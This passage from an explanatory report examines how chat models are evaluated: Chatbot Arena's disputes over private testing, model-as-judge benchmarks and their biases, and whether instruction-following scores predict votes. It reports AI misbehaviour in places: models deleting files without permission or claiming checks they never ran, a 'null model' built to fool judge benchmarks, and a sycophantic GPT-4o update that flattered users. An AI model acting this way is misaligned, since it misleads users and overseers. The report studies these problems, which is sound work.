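Style control also doesn't separate padding from useful detail. Li and colleagues point out that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment may remove credit that the model deserves. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style, because the existing data show only how length and format correlate with wins.

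Style control also cannot remove the effect of features that nobody has measured. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and added emoji and sentiment to the controls. A model would still earn points for false claims that voters believe, for a confident tone, or for the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

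### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the leaderboard when it released the models in April 2025. A few days later, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to tighten its policy.

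The rating was accurate for the experimental model, because voters preferred its answers as often as the rating implied. But readers of the leaderboard would naturally have taken it as a rating of the model they could use. The episode also shows that a developer can make a separate version of a model specifically to win votes, at least if the platform lets it enter that version.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

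Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the platform's rules favoured a few large companies. Their data came from several sources and covered two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles.

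Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, look at their ratings and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result. Each measured rating is the model's true strength plus some luck, and the highest of N ratings tends to belong to a model that was lucky. If R₁ to R_N are the measured ratings of equally good versions, the expected value of max(R₁, …, R_N) is higher than that of any single rating.

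How much this matters depends on how noisy the ratings are. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the real site twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

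LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The company estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also said the difference between the two ratings of the identical model was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

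LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. The identical models' ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If a developer tested 27 identical models with that margin, the best would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. More votes per model would reduce that excess. But 20 points can move a model several places in a crowded part of the leaderboard, as the four models ranked between the two identical entries show.

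The other source of gain is that some versions really do win more votes. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are instead selecting for whatever appeals to Arena's voters. Collecting more votes won't settle the disagreement, which is about whether the version that wins on Arena is also better for people elsewhere.

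Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. A developer that serves its own model on the site receives the prompts users send to that model, so a company with many models in many battles learns more about what voters ask. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

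LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also gave the share of open models as 40.9%, and accused Singh and colleagues of counting only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues report open-weight models separately, and the two categories together come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether such data help by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts in which a language model acts as the judge. The gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out, correctly, that this experiment involved no human votes, so it doesn't show how many rating points the data would add. But ArenaHard's prompts resemble those on the site,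 so it would be surprising if training on Arena data had no effect there.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy for favoured companies. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Private testing can be open to every developer and still mostly help companies with the money to make dozens of versions, and the counts of private models suggest that it did.

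### Rules and standing in 2026

The company kept private testing but changed how it reports the results. Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked the rating of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This addresses the luck involved in choosing the best of many versions, but not the choice of versions that suit voters' tastes. Under a policy updated the same month, LMArena (2025) lists only models that are generally available. It releases part of its data, and in December 2025 it published the code that computes the ratings, so outsiders can check some of the results.

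The source of the votes has also changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March 2026 and turns 10% of ordinary chats on the site into battles between two random models. These votes have counted since May. They come from longer and harder conversations, with more programming, but they brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates and removes both effects the same way it does for length.

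In June 2026 Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million. According to the investment research firm Sacra, much of this revenue depends on evaluations that AI developers pay for, so the company earns money from businesses whose models it ranks. When the company was founded in April 2025, it promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards any developer.

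Arena has also begun publishing measures that don't rely on preference votes. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

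### What a top rating certifies

Suppose a model leads the default text leaderboard by 100 points over a rival, and both have enough votes cast after their release. This is good evidence that Arena's users would prefer its answers to their own questions in about 64% of comparisons, counting ties as half, if the two models wrote at similar length and with similar formatting. The figure is an average over all those questions, so the lead might be larger for programming and absent for medicine. A top rating makes it likely that the person with the headache would be pleased with the reply when they read it, but voters could not judge whether it would get that person to hospital.

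## AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard: a model as the judge

Collecting votes on Chatbot Arena is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version of a model every few days. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks replace the voters with another language model, the judge. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, published in April 2024, put the cost of testing one model at $10 for AlpacaEval and $25 for Arena-Hard.

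The judge stands in for human voters, so researchers check these benchmarks by comparing their rankings with Arena's. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence of what people would vote for, and even less direct evidence of what would help them. The check can also penalise a judge for choosing a better reply than the voters did. In the headache example, a judge model might well choose "Call 999 now", but if most voters preferred the soothing reply, that choice would count as an error.

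### From a fixed set of prompts to a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people asked an early public chatbot. The model being tested answers each one, and a judge model compares its answer with that of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, is both baseline and judge. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

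Judges are often swayed by which answer comes first. AlpacaEval shows the two answers in random order, so the effect should roughly cancel out, while Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found that swapping the order changed GPT-4o's choice for 58% of pairs on AlpacaEval's prompts and 51% on Arena-Hard's. Their instructions to GPT-4o did not allow ties, so the answers in many of these pairs were probably close in quality.

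Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. LMSYS sorted 200,000 questions from Arena into more than 4,000 topics and had a model check each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it was specific and required problem-solving. It then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the tested model's answer with one from the baseline, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-step scale. LMSYS fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the verdicts, as Arena does with votes, and converts these into win rates against the baseline.

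*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from about a million logged chatbot conversations. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge. For an essay on the G20 summit, for example, the judge considers whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and includes the ancient Indian references the user wanted. WildBench also compares each model with three baselines of different strengths, because a single baseline can give a noisy or biased result.

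### Who would win if the answers were equally long?

Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a model could raise its original AlpacaEval score by writing more. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The first step is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

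P(model wins) = logistic(M + L × tanh(d / s) + D)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. M is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and D adjusts for the individual prompt, since the baseline may be much better at some tasks than others. In the middle term, d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. L measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

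The second step is to set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt and take the average. In an invented example, M is −0.4, L is 0.8, D is 0 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the total is 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

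With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The correction can also remove credit for detail that users would want, as can the style control that Arena later applied to human votes.

Length control also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the regression attributed the losses to length, the win rate was 25.9% with length control, compared with 3.7% without it. Limiting the size of L reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

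### Agreement with human rankings

The rank correlations below compare each benchmark with Arena. Those in the second column come from the researchers who introduced each method.

| Benchmark | Reported in 2024 | Liu and colleagues, 2025 (23 models) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, without length control | 0.94 (38 models) | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 (38 models) | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.94 (20 models) | 0.905 |
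| WildBench, pairwise score | 0.98 (14 models) | not tested |

The figures from 2024 already depended on which models the researchers included. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, while LMSYS reported 0.91 for the same benchmark that month, using 20 leading models. WildBench's best-known figure is also 0.98, but it is a Pearson correlation, which is a different statistic, and was calculated on six top models.

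LMSYS argued that rank correlation sets too low a standard because it doesn't account for how certain each ranking is. It proposed a stricter measure that uses only pairs of models that Arena can separate with confidence. A benchmark gets +1 if it confidently puts a pair in the same order as Arena, −1 if it confidently reverses them and 0 if it can't separate them. Averaged over these pairs, Arena-Hard scored 89% and length-controlled AlpacaEval 81%. MT-Bench, an older test with 80 questions, had a rank correlation of 0.91 but scored only about a quarter on this measure, because it could seldom separate two models.

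By 2025, length-controlled AlpacaEval sometimes disagreed sharply with Arena. Google's Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, scored 44.9%, and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 39.2%, but Arena ranked them 74th and 22nd. Length control also no longer improved AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena. Liu and colleagues used Arena's style-controlled ranking for their main comparison, but the uncorrected AlpacaEval score also correlated slightly better with the ordinary ranking (0.839, against 0.815 with length control). IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, correlated better with Arena than either AlpacaEval score did.

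Liu and colleagues suggest that correlations fell because they tested stronger models, which may be harder to rank. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the difference between the two benchmarks. AlpacaEval includes questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which nearly any recent model can answer, so the judge has little to compare except style. Arena-Hard's technical questions are easier to get wrong, and its correlation fell much less.

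### What judges reward

A model can score high on both benchmarks without being useful. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the 82.6 of the leading model when Arena-Hard came out. A high score alone therefore can't rule out cheating. The researchers designed the reply to fool the judge, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary models earned their scores this way.

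Judges can also favour a writing style when no one is trying to fool them, a concern reflected in the title of *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28% to 41% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. A "chatty" instruction also made answers longer but barely changed the win rates, so length was not the only cause. The judges may have preferred the detailed answers because they were more helpful.

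Another concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the three Claude 3 models gained between 11 and 17 points. Yi-34B, an unrelated model, gained 23.5, so the Claude models' gains are not clear evidence of self-preference. Claude tended not to rate one answer as much better than another, which would help many weaker models.

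A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

Self-preference may depend partly on what the judge is told about authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave judges a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had written each response. Labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship should prevent this effect, though a judge might still favour a familiar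 style.

### Newer judges and rubrics

Most of these biases were found in judges from 2023 and 2024, but newer judges have not clearly solved the problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five newer judges with human votes on 4,000 battles between nine systems, with hypotheses and pass marks fixed in advance. On single verdicts, the median kappa was 0.217, below the pass mark of 0.6. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Even an ideal judge would score below 1, because people disagree with each other about which answer is better.

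The judges agreed with people more on rankings than on verdicts, but their agreement on rankings varied greatly. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems, two judges each ordered only two pairs differently from the human ranking, two others each differed on six, and the last differed on 15. Haiku and Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger and more expensive Opus and Sonnet.

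Rubrics make a judge's reasons easier to inspect, but there is little evidence that they make the judge much more accurate. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding checklists raised the correlation between WildBench's individual scores and Arena's ratings from 0.905 to 0.925. Judges still favoured models from their own family when they used rubrics, according to work by Pombal and colleagues cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

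Judge models do worse when they have to predict what one particular person will like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes research reports tailored to a user's interests. Before writing a report, the tool suggests ways to personalise it. Given the profiles of simulated users, a judge model chose personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five people who tried an early version liked the two kinds about equally.

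The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers as they used the tool. These users were satisfied with 73% of its output, and their complaints included nine common faults that the team's automatic measures had missed. To see whether judges could have caught these faults, Balepur and colleagues matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time. They gave four judge models the same material the users saw, along with definitions of the faults and six examples, and none did better than always guessing "liked".

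Balepur and colleagues studied only one tool, and they acknowledge that another prompt, or a judge trained on more of this feedback, might do better. But their experiment compares judges with the people who asked for the reports, which a correlation with Arena does not do.

### Why a ranking can be better than its verdicts

A judge can be wrong about many answers and still rank models well, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose users prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge will choose A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts, and A would come out ahead in about 96% of tests with 500 prompts. If users prefer A on only 52% of prompts, A would come out ahead in about 64% of tests, which is little better than chance.

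Systematic errors do not cancel out as prompts are added. If the judge's bias toward long answers reduced A's share from 54% to 49%, more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Combining judges helps little if they share the same bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of all five judges did not beat the best individual judges, although nine systems were too few to tell whether the judges' errors were systematic or random.

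Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, provide the best evidence in defence of model judges. They tested 12 judges on 18 models, and with a strong judge the rank correlation with Arena exceeded 0.90. The judges most accurate on single verdicts did not always produce the best rankings, so a judge's errors on individual answers are a poor guide to how well it will work in a benchmark. Simple choices between two answers generally worked better than Arena-Hard's five-step scale.

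The same experiments show that this defence fails for models of similar quality. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes could not separate. Agreement fell sharply for almost every method. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's prompts, it fell by 25 points on a 100-point scale when the models were within about 40 rating points of each other. At a 40-point gap, voters would choose the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Developers often use these benchmarks to compare versions of a single model, which are likely to be at least that close, so a small lead is weak evidence that users would prefer the new version.

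## Do models that follow instructions better also win more votes?

IFEval's program can pass a reply about the wrong subject, so there is no obvious reason its scores should predict Chatbot Arena users' votes. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing the two rankings for models that have both results.

### Spearman's rank correlation

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rho (ρ), the rank correlation behind several figures in the previous sections. Each model gets a rank on both measures, and d is the difference between its two ranks. For n models,

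ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Models that tie share the average of the ranks they occupy.

As an example, here are five models from the study by Liu and colleagues:

| Model | Rank on Arena | IFEval score | Rank on IFEval | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
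| GPT-4o | 1 | 87.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 92.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 81.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 4 | 61.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79.6 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two measures rank the first pair of models in opposite orders, and likewise the last pair. Each swap lowers ρ by the same amount, although the IFEval scores are about 4 points apart in the first pair and 18 in the last.

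### A strong correlation across 23 models

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues published correlations between several benchmarks and Arena's April 2025 style-controlled ranking of 23 models. The correlation was 0.919 for loose IFEval scores and 0.880 for strict scores.

No other single benchmark in the comparison did better than loose IFEval. The closest was a test in which GPT-4o judged answers to Arena-Hard's prompts (0.911), followed by Arena-Hard itself (0.905). Strict IFEval was slightly behind both.

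The correlation of 0.919 between IFEval and Arena results is the strongest evidence that following instructions and winning votes are related. Luck can't plausibly explain it, because with 23 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.97. A shared preference for long or heavily formatted answers is also an unlikely explanation, since style control removes much of that effect from the Arena ranking. The model with the higher IFEval score also ranked higher in Arena in 218 of the 251 pairs without a tie (87%), so IFEval scores are a good basis for choosing between two of these models when no votes are available.

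IFEval may also measure something that model judges miss. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's IFEval rank with its rank under the GPT-4o judge, the correlation with Arena rose from 0.911 to 0.958. Part of the gain may come from averaging two noisy rankings, which usually helps somewhat even if they measure the same thing.

### The ten highest-ranked models

The 23 models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked tenth on Arena at the time, to Tülu 2 70B, ranked 119th. People choosing a model usually want to compare a few good ones, so the last column below gives the correlations for only the ten of these models that Arena ranks highest. The figures in that column, and the IFEval figure for all 23 models, do not appear in the paper. They were calculated from the scores it prints for every model.

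| Benchmark | All 23 models | Arena's top ten of the 23 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard's prompts | 0.911 | 0.55 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.34 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.16 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the highest IFEval score of all 23 models, 92.2, but it shares 37th place on Arena with GPT-4o mini, which scores 84.3 on IFEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks 18th on Arena with an IFEval score of 87.2, while Llama 3.1 70B ranks 56th with a slightly higher score of 87.9.

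The correlations also fall for judge-based benchmarks, which were designed to predict human preferences, so the drop isn't evidence that instruction following in particular conflicts with winning votes.

### Restriction of range

A correlation usually gets weaker when we look only at a narrow range of cases, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. A wide set of models includes many easy comparisons. When one model is in Arena's top ten and the other is among the remaining 13, IFEval and Arena rank the two in the same order in 124 of 130 pairs. When both are in the top ten, the order matches in only 29 of the 43 pairs without a tie, and guessing would get about half right.

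The top ten's IFEval scores lie between 83.8 and 92.2. With 541 prompts, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so several of the ten could change places on a similar test with new prompts. The other 13 models' scores range from 56.5 to 87.9, so noise of the same size would change their order much less. For these 13, the correlation between IFEval and Arena is 0.87.

We can estimate how far a correlation r should fall from selection alone:

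r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread (standard deviation) of Arena ratings among the selected models, divided by the spread among all models. If ratings follow a bell curve, u is about 0.57 for the top 10 of 23 models. A correlation of 0.90 would then fall to about 0.76, even if the two measures were related in the same way for good and poor models.

Ten models are too few to tell whether the two measures diverge among strong models. The observed value of 0.41 is well below 0.76, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.83. The data are therefore compatible with selection alone, or with a much weaker relationship or none among the top models.

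### Translation and length instructions

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop between two instruction tests. The benchmark has 7,344 translation requests in seven languages, with added requirements such as using glossary terms or preserving a JSON file's structure. Programs check most of the requirements, and a judge model scores style and use of context. Breaking any strict requirement reduces the score for the whole request to zero.

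Across 15 models, most with 0.8 to 31 billion parameters, IFEval scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores on this benchmark. Among the top eight models, the correlation was 0.65. For IFBench, which tests constraints that IFEval lacks, the correlation was 0.87 across all 15 models and 0.55 among the top eight. Sun and colleagues attribute the high correlations mainly to model size, because the smallest models score lowest on every test and the largest score highest.

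The comparison shows that a correlation can fall sharply among the best models, even between two tests of instruction following. Specialised training is one likely reason. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the second-highest IFEval score, 93.2, but came fifth in the translation test, behind two smaller models that Tencent had trained for translation. The comparison involves no human votes, so it can't show whether instruction following predicts preferences.

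Following length instructions seems less closely related to winning votes. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and scored how close they came. For exact-length requests, writing too little lowers the score more than writing too much. A model asked for 100 words scores 61 out of 100 if it writes 90, and 82 if it writes 110. All but two models averaged 60 or less on exact lengths.

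For the 15 models that also had Arena ratings, the rank correlation between length scores and votes ranged from 0.50 for conversations with several turns to 0.71 for hard prompts. Recalculating it with the overall Arena ratings gives 0.49, but this falls to about zero without the three models at the bottom of both lists, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 has the second-highest Arena rating of the 15 but comes 12th on length. OpenAI's o3-mini has by far the best length score, 75.4, and comes sixth on Arena.

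With only 12 models, a correlation of zero doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Arena users presumably rarely ask for exactly 4,096 words, so a model could be bad at this without losing many votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that following length instructions is a distinct ability that overall leaderboard scores do not fully capture.

### General capability as a common cause

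IFEval scores predict votes well across a wide range of models, even though IFEval doesn't check whether an answer is any good. The most likely explanation is that general capability raises both IFEval scores and vote share. A model with more parameters and better training is more likely to count sentences correctly and to give a useful answer about tax or software.

The scores that Liu and colleagues published fit this explanation. Wherever their list includes models of different sizes from the same generation of a family, the larger ones do better on both measures. For example, the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 score 79.6, 87.9 and 89.3 on IFEval and rank 103rd, 56th and 22nd on Arena.

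Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, gave 60 models 44 tasks, a much larger set, and used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities behind the scores. Eight factors were enough to explain 85% of the variance, their target. Many of the benchmarks therefore draw on overlapping abilities, which is why their scores rise and fall together.

But this analysis finds eight factors, not a single ability. One mainly reflects instruction-following and text-generation tasks, and it is separate from the factor for general language understanding. Maimon and colleagues also show that two models with almost identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, have very different strengths across the eight factors. The method finds patterns in scores but can't establish what causes them, so general capability as the explanation remains an inference, although a well-supported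 one.

### RSI Arena: ten models built from the same base

One way to test this explanation is to compare models of the same size and basic training, as Huang and colleagues did in a study published in October 2026. Ten leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, worked as agents that wrote code and ran training jobs on their own. Each had to turn the same Nvidia base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into a good assistant. They chose their own data and methods, and had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 to spend on calls to AI models.

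Huang and colleagues tested the resulting assistants on 20 benchmarks and summarised the results using the 12 on which Nvidia's own assistant, built from the same base model, was clearly better than that base model. They measured progress on each benchmark from 0% (the base model's score) to 100% (the score of Nvidia's assistant). On IFBench, for example, the base model scored 15.0, Nvidia's assistant 33.3 and the model trained by Astra 27.7, which is 69% progress. A model's overall progress is the median of its 12 percentages.

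People also compared the assistants in blind battles like those on Arena, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The ratings for this round use 795 votes. Benchmark progress and ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Both are above about 0.65, the level at which a correlation across ten models is unlikely to be due to chance.

Size and basic training can't explain the correlation, because all ten models share them. The models differed in how well each agent did the rest of the training. That could be a common cause of better instruction following and more votes, since an agent that chooses good data and fixes its bugs is likely to improve many skills at once.

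Benchmarks varied widely in how well their scores correlated with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, where a judge model rates answers to real users' requests, but 0.10 for one mathematics competition and −0.30 for another. The model that scored best in the first competition came eighth with voters. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes reached the length limit before answering, and the site then had to force a final answer.

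IFBench is the closest of these benchmarks to IFEval. Its correlation with the ratings, recalculated from the published scores, is 0.57, or 0.38 with style control. Neither is high enough to rule out chance. The ten models' IFBench scores ranged only from 21.3% to 27.7%, and each has a margin of error of about five points because the test has only 300 prompts. Noise this large would hide much of any real relationship.

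### What changed in the second round

Each agent then received the 213 to 276 battles its own model had been in, along with people's votes, and had three more days to improve the model. People rated the new versions in a second arena, again alongside Nvidia's assistant, which was unchanged and served as a baseline. Eight of the ten models improved relative to it in the style-controlled ratings.

The table shows rank correlations with the style-controlled ratings. The last column compares the change in each model's benchmark result with the change in its rating relative to Nvidia's assistant. The IFBench figures are recalculated from the published scores.

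| Measure | First round | Second round | Changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| IFBench | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.17 |

Models that improved more on benchmarks did not tend to gain more with voters. For example, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was rated lowest in the first round, when its median answer was 61 tokens long. After the DeepSeek agent studied the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the model gained 172 rating points relative to Nvidia's assistant, even with style control. Its benchmark progress rose by only four percentage points, and its IFBench score rose from 24.3% to 26.0%.

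The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points and its IFBench score dropped from 25.0% to 16.3%. Much of the fall in progress was due to answer formatting. One science test requires a last line beginning "Answer:", and the new version left it out of 1,435 of its 1,584 answers, compared with 80 before. The model failed to follow an instruction, but people chatting with it had no reason to ask for such a line, so leaving it out would not have lost the model any votes.

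The figure of −0.19 is weak evidence that the changes are unrelated. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Changes are also harder to measure than levels because each one combines the errors of two measurements, and most of the benchmark changes were small, with the median model moving by only two percentage points. The agents had new training time as well as the votes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

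### Why raising one score may not raise the other

A simple model can explain how two measures can agree across models and still not move together. Let G be a model's general capability, a its extra skill at the constraints in an instruction test, and b any extra appeal to voters, such as a pleasant tone. Then

instruction score = G + a
votes = G + b

Suppose G, a and b are independent. If the standard deviation of G across models is three times that of a or b, the correlation between the two measures is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. Among models of similar capability, where G might vary only as much as a and b, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. If a developer trains a model only on constraints, a goes up while G and b stay the same, so the instruction score rises and the votes don't change. A correlation of 0.90 across models doesn't rule this out, because it reflects differences in G.

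Training a model to follow instructions better can lower its preference win rate. In experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, training a Tülu 3 model only on constraints lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, although AlpacaEval uses a model as the judge and so gives only indirect evidence about human votes. A model could presumably also win more votes without following instructions any better, if training made its answers longer or friendlier.

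Developers usually improve many things at once in a new generation of a model, and its IFEval score and Arena rank then tend to improve together. In the scores published by Liu and colleagues, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen models went from 61.8 to 83.5 to 87.3 on IFEval over three generations, while their Arena ranks went from 92nd to 73rd to 51st. Three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters show the same pattern. But version 3.1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scores 2.5 points higher on IFEval than version 3 and ranks seven places lower on Arena. A higher IFEval score is therefore a reasonable sign that voters will like a new generation more than the last, unless the developer raised the score by training the model specifically to satisfy constraints.

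### What would settle the question for today's best models

The models in the 2025 comparison are now well behind the frontier. IFEval can no longer separate the leading models well, since Sun and colleagues measured 96.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new comparison would need a harder test, such as IFBench, on which the same model scored 71.3%. It would also need many models of similar quality. If the true correlation among them were 0.4, researchers would need nearly 50 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Arena rates enough models for this, but the fiftieth-ranked model is unlikely to be close in quality to the first.

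An experiment would test cause and effect more directly. A developer could take one strong model, train a copy of it to follow a wider range of instructions, and enter both anonymously on Arena. About 2,400 votes between the two would give the same chance of detecting a 20-point rating difference. Repeating this with several models and training methods would show whether better instruction following wins votes, loses them or makes no difference.

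None of the studies above makes either comparison for the leading models of 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone else has published one.

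## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approved by users, then withdrawn

A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait months to see how it affects users, so it relies on quicker measures. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users who tried the update before launch liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within a week of its release.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If the person with the sudden headache hoped it was only stress, a sycophantic reply would be that it probably was.

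### A new reward signal

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves.

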